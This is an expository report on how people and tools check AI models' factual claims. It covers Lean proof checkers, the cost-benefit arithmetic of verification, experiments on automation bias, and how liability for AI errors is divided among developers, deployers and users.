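Neither task involved checking facts, and every agent was a Claude model. Still, a team of research agents can have the same weakness if each is responsible for its own notes or chapter and none has to compare the final sentences with the sources. The results suggest giving one agent that job, access to the original pages, and the authority to change the text.

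### Proof checkers

Mathematical proofs can be checked without relying on a language model's judgement. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a person or a model states a theorem in formal notation and writes out a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks whether every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The result does not depend on whether the author is careless or biased, or has made the same mistake as every other model. The reader has to trust only the kernel, the computer it runs on and the axioms.

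AI systems produced several major results in 2026 with proofs of this kind. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can lead to infinite speeds. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science (September 2026). In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the result, which came with a Lean proof, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

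Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what readers think it means. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a separate proof for a fluid with no outside force, as Terence Tao explained in a post that month. A proof checker can confirm both theorems, but a person has to read the formal statements to know which one covers the case they care about, which is usually far less work than reading the proofs.

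Software has the same division between a proof and the statement it proves. A programmer might specify that a sorting program must return a list in increasing order, but forget to require that the list contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker would accept a proof that it does.

In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that, in work with its partner Theorem, Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 existing open-source libraries, sometimes after first fixing bugs. Such proofs used to take experts years, and the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. The new guarantees are narrow, however. For example, the proof for a RISC-V chip library shows that single-threaded test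 programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or show that the library does everything its users want.

Most of what chatbots write has no checker like this. If someone defined Mia Holdner's birthday in Lean as April 7, the kernel would accept a proof that she was not born on April 1. The conclusion follows from the definition, but the definition is wrong, and no axiom of mathematics implies the right date. Statements about people, events and medicines also depend on records and observations. Many use words with no exact definition, such as the claim that a drug is "generally well tolerated". A program can check the calculations in an answer, such as a person's age at death given two dates, but the dates still need a source.

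## How well people check what models tell them

Automatic checkers miss some false claims and flag some true ones, so people still have to decide which statements to look up. Checking takes time, and most checks only confirm that a statement was right.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if the average loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

$$p \cdot c \cdot H > k$$

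Here $p$ is the probability that the statement is wrong, $c$ is the probability that the check catches the error, $H$ is the harm from acting on the error, and $k$ is the cost of the check.

Suppose a small business asks a chatbot for a tax deadline, and acting on a wrong date would cost it $500 in penalties. An employee can look up the date for $5 worth of time and would catch a wrong one 80% of the time. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8, which is more than the check costs. At an error rate of 1%, it prevents an average loss of only $4, so it is not worth making. The break-even error rate is $k/(cH) = 5/(0.8 \times 500)$, or 1.25%.

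For 1,000 questions like this one, the results are:

| Error rate | Better choice | Wrong dates caught | Wrong dates acted on | Penalties | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Check | 16 | 4 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| 1% | Don't check | 0 | 10 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

The business is better off with the more accurate model, but it acts on ten wrong dates instead of four, and each one does as much harm as before. If its clients paid the penalties, the business would save $5,000 and the clients would lose an extra $3,000, so its incentive to check depends on who is liable.

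The rule leaves out the harm of rejecting right answers. It also requires the employee to know the model's error rate on tax deadlines. Few users know such error rates, so they tend to judge an answer by how it reads.

### Fluency and detail as cues

People who don't know a subject often hesitate or stay vague, so fluency and detail are some evidence that a person knows it. They are much weaker evidence with a language model, which can be just as fluent and specific about a birthday that was not in its training data as about one that was.

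*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations affect people's agreement with a model's answers. The researchers gave 308 US adults hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an imaginary model, which was right half the time. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Participants agreed more often with wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. When the answer was right, an explanation also cut the share of participants who were likely to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28%.

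Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The wrong answer about Brazil, for example, was "yes", but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil at just under half. When the explanation contradicted itself, 70% of participants still agreed with the wrong answer, compared with 83% when it was consistent. The size of this difference is uncertain because so few explanations were contradictory.

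False details can also influence people who have accurate information in front of them. In an experiment in *When Hallucinations Travel*, 295 people read an AI reply and standard information about medications before choosing one. The more severe the reply's hallucinations, the more they shifted participants' understanding of a risk.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people both to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a strict measure of the second error, which counts how often wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgement.

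Experience gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had made up the AI product, so the experiment measured how much radiologists deferred to what looked like a machine's advice, not the effect of a real system.

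Language models can mislead trained doctors too. A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course covering how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group averaged 73% on diagnostic score and the other group 85%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than none.

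Some of this deference is not specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who wrote medical advice themselves and attributed some of it to an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered participants' accuracy whether or not it was labelled as coming from an AI.

People also ignore good advice from models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious of models could therefore make their decisions worse.

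### How often people check in everyday use

A user can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to AI errors. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and from reliance (letting the answer affect a decision). All 18 studies in its main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. None was a trial with practising lawyers or programmers.

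Most users say they check at least sometimes. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 respondents said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had said about the topic. Thirty-nine percent of respondents cited high stakes as a reason to check.

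Records of behaviour show much less checking, at least through links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* drew on the browsing of 900 US adults, who made nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, and in 15% when there was none. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits, as Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reports. These are shares of visits, so the share of people who ever follow a source could be higher. Many searches need no check, because the answer is unimportant or the user half knew it already.

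Users show more doubt in conversations with chatbots. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies to 368,644 answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases, but the rate varied widely. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These highly sceptical conversations were more common in technical help than in writing, perhaps because a failed fix shows the user that something is wrong.

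The 28.7% figure does not measure how often users verify answers, because a user who types "Are you sure?" only gets more output from the same model. The data also omit anything users looked up elsewhere and cover only answers that users replied to.

Many of the answers gave users little to check. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% invoked research, experts or another authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. Their program for detecting such appeals to authority was right in only two-thirds of a small sample. If that rate held across all the answers, the first figure would fall to about 21%. Some links may also have been lost when the conversations were exported. Even so, the answers mentioned an authority much more often than they gave users a way to consult it.

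### Which remedies help?

A remedy should reduce reliance on wrong answers without reducing reliance on right ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three remedies on 400 people using difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the advice with a standing disclaimer, another saw it with doubtful words highlighted, and a third saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

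The table compares their results with the effect of sources and explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Each cell gives the figure without the remedy, then with it:

| Addition to the answer | Experiment | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Bo and colleagues, LSAT | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% |
| Highlighted doubtful words | Bo and colleagues, LSAT | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% |
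| Answer only implied | Bo and colleagues, LSAT | 56% → 37% | 66% → 58% |
| Sources, with no explanation | Kim and colleagues | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% |
| Sources, with an explanation | Kim and colleagues | 83% → 77% | 78% → 80% |
| Explanation, with no sources | Kim and colleagues | 78% → 83% | 67% → 78% |

The two experiments are not directly comparable. Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, while Kim and colleagues counted all agreement, including by people who would have given the same answer anyway.

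On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer was the only remedy that significantly improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed. It had no significant effect on that ratio when people estimated how many beans were in a jar. A disclaimer also made little difference in a trial with 186 medical students by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. The students diagnosed ambiguous cases, then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. About 16% changed their minds with a prominent warning and 15% without one. However, so few students followed the advice even without a warning that there was little reliance for a warning to reduce, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

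General warnings about AI may make people trust it less without affecting how they use a particular answer. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which an intervention lowered trust in AI as a source but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. They found descriptions of where a system tends to fail more promising, as these helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

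People can be much less likely to rely on an answer when it expresses uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up. People relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". Hedging helps only if the model does it mainly when it is wrong. If it hedges on right answers, people will spend time checking them or reject them.

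Confidence labels had much weaker effects in an experiment by Warren and colleagues, in which 5,151 people each rated one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Labels and source icons slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. The ratings do not show whether anyone would have checked the answer. When the team interviewed eight users, some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so users didn't need to.

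A warning about a particular answer gives people more to act on. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from the judgements of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The score included cases with correct recommendations, so the gain already accounts for any good advice they rejected. The trial does not separate the effects of the rating and the benchmark figure, and the rating would help less with errors that all the models share.

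Highlighting has had mixed results. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people researching products with a language model spotted errors substantially more often when doubtful information was colour-coded. Their decisions became more accurate, and most other measures did not change. On the LSAT questions, highlighting reduced reliance on bad advice, but reliance on good advice seems to have fallen too. The task may explain the difference, since a reader can look up a doubtful product detail, but the flaw in a logical argument may not be in the words the model gave a low probability.

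In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources were the only addition that made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the model was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The sources in the experiment were also real and relevant, whereas links that do not support an answer could make it seem more credible without helping anyone check it.

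Asking people to decide before they see the output gives them their own answer to compare with it, but they can still follow bad advice. Every participant in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, and 56% of those without a remedy still followed wrong advice on the LSAT questions. Because everyone answered first, the experiment could not measure the effect of doing so. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, which gives no strong reason to insist on one order. Deciding first is also of little use to someone looking up a fact they don't know, such as Mia Holdner's birthday, because a guess would not help them judge the model's answer.

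Remedies that lower reliance on all advice, right or wrong, become less useful as models improve. The advice in Bo and colleagues' LSAT experiment was wrong half the time. If instead 90 out of 100 pieces of advice that contradicted people's first answers were right, then at the rates in the table, highlighting would stop people from following about two of the ten wrong ones and 13 of the 90 right ones. That would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did at least seven times as much harm as missing right advice. The fall in reliance on right advice was not statistically significant, so the real trade-off could be better or worse.

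### Who is able to check

Experts who can see the evidence can catch most of a system's errors, but they do not always do so. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined tissue samples with and without an AI model's prediction. The prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, but only 12 met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an error. The model's errors may have been easier to resist because it classified images and did not write fluent arguments. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment did far worse, although they also had the images in front of them.

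People without expertise may be unable to use even accurate help. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given only the scenarios. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. The models tested are now old, but greater accuracy alone would not help a patient know which symptoms to mention or which suggestion to take seriously.

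Users differ in both the cost of checking, $c$, and the share of errors they catch, $k$. Suppose acting on a wrong tax deadline costs $500. An accountant might confirm the date for $2 worth of time and catch 95% of errors, so checking is worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.4%. Someone who finds tax guidance hard to follow might spend $40 worth of time and catch 40% of errors, which raises the break-even rate to 20%. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, checking is not worthwhile for the second person, but acting on the unchecked answer still carries an average loss of $25. They would do better to pay an accountant if one charges less than about $24 to confirm the date.

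How well people check also depends on the claim. Anyone can check a deadline against an official source, but checking whether a treatment "works well for most people" may require reading and weighing several trials. People sometimes skip even easy checks. Some lawyers have filed documents citing cases that do not exist, though they could have looked them up in minutes.

### Long reports and agents' work

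Checking a long report takes many hours. The two postgraduates who checked about 120 claims for HalluHard spent about ten hours, or five minutes per claim. At that pace, a report with 200 claims would take almost 17 hours. If 2% of the claims are false, the report contains four errors. A reader who checks 20 random claims in each such report, and catches 80% of the errors among them, will find on average about one error for every three reports.

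Checking the claims that matter most is a better use of the time. If a recommendation depends on five figures, a reader can check all five in under half an hour and skip the background details. But the reader needs to understand the argument well enough to know which figures it depends on, and some users skip that step. In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues summarise, 77 people did quizzes, summaries and trip planning with a model whose answers contained planted false information. Those who relied on it too much often pasted whole paragraphs and started without first trying to understand the task. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which automation bias increased as verification became more complex, so people may check longer outputs less, even though those outputs need more checking.

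Agents add another difficulty because they act on their own intermediate conclusions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that a wrong judgement can become embedded in a chain of execution, evaluation and replanning. Suppose an agent misreads a tax deadline, schedules a payment for the wrong day and emails the date to 50 clients. Each step increases the harm and makes the error harder to trace, because a reviewer who sees only the finished schedule has to work backwards to the misread deadline.

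Checking before the emails go out takes much less work. The agent could pause there and show the reviewer the date next to the passage it came from, so the reviewer only has to compare one sentence with one source. But if the agent paused before every minor step, the reviewer would soon have as many checks to do as in the 200-claim report.

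## Who should do the checking

One party can check a model's answers while another pays for the errors. For example, a hospital's doctors could check a model's advice while the developer compensated patients for errors the doctors missed. But people tend to check more carefully when they would bear the loss, so a rule about who pays also affects who checks.

### Grounds for assigning the duty

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Steven Shavell's 1987 economic analysis of accident law, in which liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a model gives the wrong date for a tax deadline and 100,000 people ask about it. If each of them spends $5 worth of time looking it up, the checks cost $500,000, while the developer might correct the error once for $1,000. But the developer cannot do this for every fact, because it does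 not know which ones people will rely on. An accountant has to look up only the deadline she needs. The developer can therefore prevent widely shared errors most cheaply, while users are often better placed to check claims that few other people need. An airline that deploys a chatbot can prevent errors about its baggage fees most cheaply, because it wrote the rules.

Whoever is responsible for checking also needs to know when a check is worthwhile. Developers can measure error rates across many subjects, and deployers can compare a sample of their chatbots' answers with their own records. Users rarely know any error rate, although a pharmacist may notice an impossible dose that the developer and deployer would miss.

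Control is also divided. The developer influences how readily the model abstains, the deployer decides whether the chatbot may quote fees, and the user decides whether to act on the answer. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents, would assign responsibility to whoever can best prevent, monitor or control a risk. Under this scheme, an agent's provider is responsible for missing logs and for actions the user did not authorise, while the platform where the agent works is responsible for its own negligent security.

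Another argument is that those who profit from a system should pay for its errors. The developer sells access, the airline spends less on staff, and a professional user can take on more clients, while a passenger gains only a quicker answer.

A language model's errors can harm people who did not choose to use it. A patient may not know that her doctor consulted a model, and she cannot check its advice if she never sees it. Those who could check it may not take her full loss into account. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents an economic model in which each deployer pays the whole cost of its checks but bears only part of the harm from errors, so it checks too little. A business has the same reason to skip checks on a tax deadline if its clients would pay the penalties for a mistake.

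These grounds can conflict. A passenger who could confirm a baggage fee in one minute may be the person who can check the chatbot's answer most easily. But the airline chose the chatbot and profits from it. If checking were the passenger's duty, the airline would have less reason to correct the error, and every later passenger would have to check too. A developer may know how often its model is wrong about medicines but not know that a clinic uses it to set doses.

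One response is to make several parties liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that when more than one party can reduce the harm, any party that bears no liability will invest too little in reducing it. It also argues that, under current rules, the person who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the search or memory component that caused the error is not.

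### A surgeon and an AI recommendation

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how liability affects both checking and accuracy. An expert, such as a surgeon deciding whether to operate, chooses between a safe option, worth 0 to her, and a risky one, worth $V$. If the patient's condition is unsuitable for surgery, which has probability $q$, operating causes harm $H$ to the patient and a reputational loss $d$ to the surgeon.

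The surgeon can buy an AI system that recommends for or against operating. With probability $\rho$, which the paper calls the system's accuracy, its information is sound and its recommendation is right. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. After a recommendation to operate, the probability that operating is safe is

$$\beta = \frac{(1+\rho)(1-q)}{(1+\rho)(1-q) + (1-\rho)q}$$

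Suppose $q$ is 0.3, the benefit is 1, the harm is 10 and there is no reputational loss. Without the system, operating is worth 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2 on average, so the surgeon should choose the safe option. With an accuracy of 0.5, a favourable recommendation raises the probability of safety from 0.7 to 0.875. Operating is then worth 1 − 0.125 × 10 = −0.25, which is still harmful. With an accuracy of 0.8, the recommendation raises the probability to about 0.955, and operating is worth about 0.55.

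The surgeon can also check the recommendation. Suppose a check costs 0.3 and exposes 80% of hallucinations, in which case she chooses the safe option. The table gives average values for each favourable recommendation:

| | Accuracy 0.5 | Accuracy 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to everyone of operating without a check | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| Value to everyone of checking first | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Value to the surgeon of operating without a check, if the developer is liable | 1 | 1 |

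Under what De Chiara and colleagues call operator liability, the professional user, here the surgeon, pays for the harm. Her own gains and losses then match everyone's combined, so she makes the best choice in both cases, checking at an accuracy of 0.5 and operating without checking at 0.8. Under developer liability, she keeps the benefit and the developer pays for the harm. She then operates without checking in both cases, even though this does more harm than good at 0.5.

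The developer can protect itself by raising the price. But at an accuracy of 0.5, the system recommends operating 60% of the time, so the surgeon would pay at most 0.6 to use it. The developer would expect to pay 0.75 in damages, so unless it could improve the system, it would not sell it. Developer liability might therefore deprive patients of a system that would have been useful with checks.

Reputation makes the surgeon more careful even when someone else is liable, but not always to the right degree. She may use and check a system so inaccurate that a liable surgeon would not use it at all. If checking takes too much effort to be worthwhile for someone with only her reputation at stake, she may refuse a system that a liable surgeon would use with checks.

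### Who pays for better accuracy?

Operator liability gives the surgeon the right incentive to check, but it gives the developer no incentive to improve the system. De Chiara and colleagues assume that buyers know the technology's baseline accuracy but cannot see how much a developer has improved on it. A developer could promise a more accurate system, charge more for it and then not spend the money on improving it. Buyers expect this and pay only for the baseline, so the developer invests nothing.

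Developer liability changes this because each error can cost the developer $H$. If the surgeon does not check, the probability of harm is $q(1-\rho)/2$. The developer keeps improving the system until the cost of a little more accuracy equals the damages it saves:

$$\text{marginal cost of accuracy} = \frac{qH}{2}$$

If the surgeon checks and catches a share $m$ of hallucinations, the right side shrinks to $(1-m)qH/2$. With the numbers above, raising accuracy by 0.01 saves the developer 0.015 per use without checks but only 0.003 with them. Better human checkers can therefore lead to a less accurate system, and De Chiara and colleagues show that accuracy can fall further than is desirable. Even a liable developer invests too little in accuracy, because it ignores some of the benefit to the surgeon.

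The paper includes a numerical example with a benefit of 4, a harm of 20 and a reputational loss of 4. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The table applies the paper's formulas to four levels of baseline accuracy. "Total gain" is the combined profit of the expert and the developer after they compensate anyone harmed.

| Baseline accuracy | Result if the expert is liable | Total gain | Result if the developer is liable | Total gain |
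|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Accuracy 0.2, with checks | 0.20 | System not sold | 0 |
| 0.5 | Accuracy 0.5, with checks | 1.12 | Accuracy 0.63, no checks | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | Accuracy 0.8, with checks | 2.04 | Accuracy 0.89, no checks | 2.19 |
| 0.9 | Accuracy 0.9, no checks | 2.36 | Accuracy 0.98, no checks | 2.60 |

Operator liability is better until baseline accuracy reaches about 0.65, and developer liability is better after that. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that, for risky activities, operator liability can be better only if it leads the expert to check, and that developer liability is always better once baseline accuracy is high enough. For activities safe enough to be worth doing without any advice, developer liability is better at every level of accuracy.

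A legislator could not pick a single date for shifting liability from operators to developers, because models are much more accurate at some tasks than at others. It might be reasonable to hold the developer liable when a model summarises a short letter, but the operator liable when the same model recommends surgery.

Better technology can also lead users to stop checking when checks are still needed. Suppose the surgeon in the first example would suffer a reputational loss of 8 from a harmful operation, and the developer is liable for the patient's harm. She checks until accuracy reaches about 0.66, when the risk to her reputation no longer justifies the cost of checking. If the patient's harm is also counted, checks are worthwhile up to about 0.88. So if accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.67, she stops checking, and the probability of harm per use rises from about 1% to 5%. De Chiara and colleagues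 show that the total gain can fall for this reason, even after allowing for the developer's response.

### Liability that depends on checking

A compromise would make the developer liable only if the expert had checked; otherwise, the expert would pay for the harm. De Chiara and colleagues find that this rule encourages more checking than either of the other rules, sometimes too much. In the first example, with an accuracy of 0.8 and no reputational loss, a check is not worth its cost of 0.3. But checking would save the surgeon about 0.45 in expected damages, so she would do it anyway.

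The surgeon might also ignore what she found. If she had to prove only that she had checked, she could find a hallucination, operate anyway and leave the developer to pay. To prevent this, a court would need to know the result of the check, but she would have little reason to record an unfavourable one. A strong concern for her reputation would also stop her from ignoring a hallucination.

For low-risk activities, the rule can encourage checks whose only purpose is to shift liability. Less effective checks are more attractive because they are less likely to find a problem that would leave the expert liable.

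The rule also stops working once systems are so accurate that experts no longer find it worthwhile to check. The developer is then no longer liable and has no incentive to invest, and De Chiara and colleagues again find developer liability better. At intermediate accuracy, the conditional rule weakens the case for operator liability, which can be the best of the three rules only if the expert has little reputation at stake and cannot prove what her check found.

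### Does the model fit real systems?

The conflict between checking and investment depends on the assumption that buyers cannot see how accurate a system is. If they could, they would pay more for a more accurate one, and operator liability would lead to both the right checks and the right investment. Independent tests such as AA-Omniscience make accuracy partly visible, but they measure general recall, and a hospital needs to know how often a model gets doses wrong in its own wards. Publishing error rates for particular tasks could reduce the need for developer liability.

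The model also assumes that experts estimate risks correctly and respond sensibly to incentives. In experiments, errors in AI output misled even physicians trained to evaluate it. Liability cannot make an expert check an answer she mistakenly considers safe, so operator liability may lead to less checking than the model predicts.

The incentive to check also depends on who suffers the harm. A company that would lose its own data by trusting a model has the right incentive to check, even without a liability rule. When the harm falls on others and nobody is liable, the expert checks too little and the developer invests nothing.

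Dividing the damages gives some of the benefits of both rules. In the first example, with an accuracy of 0.5, the surgeon starts checking once she bears about 63% of the harm. The developer would pay the remaining 37%, but only for errors that her check missed, so its incentive to invest would be about 7% of what it would be if it were fully liable and she did not check. The best division therefore depends on whether checking or investment would prevent more harm.

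Companies can also try to change how responsibility is divided between them and their users. Some developers warn users to verify answers, which may reduce the developers' legal responsibility. In 2023, Microsoft instead promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to investing in prevention.

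Damages have less effect on a company or professional that could not afford to pay them, so the authorities may need to impose safety requirements before a system goes on sale. De Chiara and colleagues model only one developer, so they leave open whether competition would increase investment.

Another simplification is that the model has no separate deployer. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also treats the developer and deployer as one party, arguing that two companies can agree by contract how to share a loss. That may work for a hospital chain with good lawyers, but a small clinic may have to accept the developer's standard terms. The patient is not a party to the contract in either case.

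### Responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands

A liability rule can compensate people without establishing whether anyone was to blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that nobody would be to blame for what some machines do. He reasoned that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she has enough knowledge and control. The maker of a machine that keeps learning in use cannot predict what it will do, and its operator cannot control it. One of his examples is a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour.

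The argument is weaker for language models than it first appears. A developer can measure how often its model's answers are false, even though it cannot predict which ones will be. If it knows that 2% of the doses its model gives are wrong, it can foresee that some patients will receive a wrong dose.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem of responsibility for AI into four gaps. A culpability gap arises when everyone involved in a harm has a legitimate excuse. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions, as when a doctor cannot explain a model's diagnosis to a patient. In a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens. An active responsibility gap arises before any harm, when engineers, managers or users do not recognise their duty to prevent it or lack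 the means or motivation to act.

Culpability gaps are older than AI. In large organisations, so many people contribute to an outcome that it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Suppose a patient receives the wrong dose because a model misread a table in an outdated leaflet. The developer had warned that errors were possible, the search company had indexed the leaflet correctly, the hospital had told staff to check, and the nurse had 12 other patients. Everyone has a plausible excuse, which leaves the patient with nobody to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that such gaps weaken people's incentive to take care, make compensation less likely and can encourage a search for a scapegoat.

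Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject three common responses to the responsibility gap. Fatalists, among whom they count Matthias, treat the gap as unavoidable. Deflationists deny that AI creates a new problem. Solutionists expect a single technical or legal remedy, such as explainable AI or strict liability, to close it. Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would compensate the patient, but it would not enable the nurse to explain her decision or give her time to check the dose. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour designing the whole arrangement of people and machines so that it responds to human reasons and suits the abilities of the people in charge.

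*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) divides responsibility among developers, institutions and users, but argues that sharing responsibility neither dilutes it nor makes the shares equal. An institution that lets unverified output into important work is responsible for doing so, even if its staff should have noticed a problem.

### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the system's human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

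One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the aircraft's nose when they needed to lower it. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes and gave less attention to the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up, and to the controls, which did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. Automation had also given the two junior pilots little practice at flying by hand. Elish does not deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she objects that automation had spread control of the aircraft among many people while responsibility stayed with the crew.

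She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking did not work while Uber's system was driving.

The nearest human does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known about the overdoses, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on the case and found the manufacturer at fault. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has established its causes.

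*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in current AI. Companies promise a "human in the loop", which shifts liability to users and contractors, while the providers disclaim responsibility for later harm. Unlike the pilots, someone who reviews a written answer usually has more than a few seconds. But a doctor who has to approve 100 AI-written notes in an hour has 36 seconds for each, too little time to compare it with the patient's records.

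Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 US adults to act as jurors in written cases where an AI system had contributed to harm, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again. In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, they assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user.

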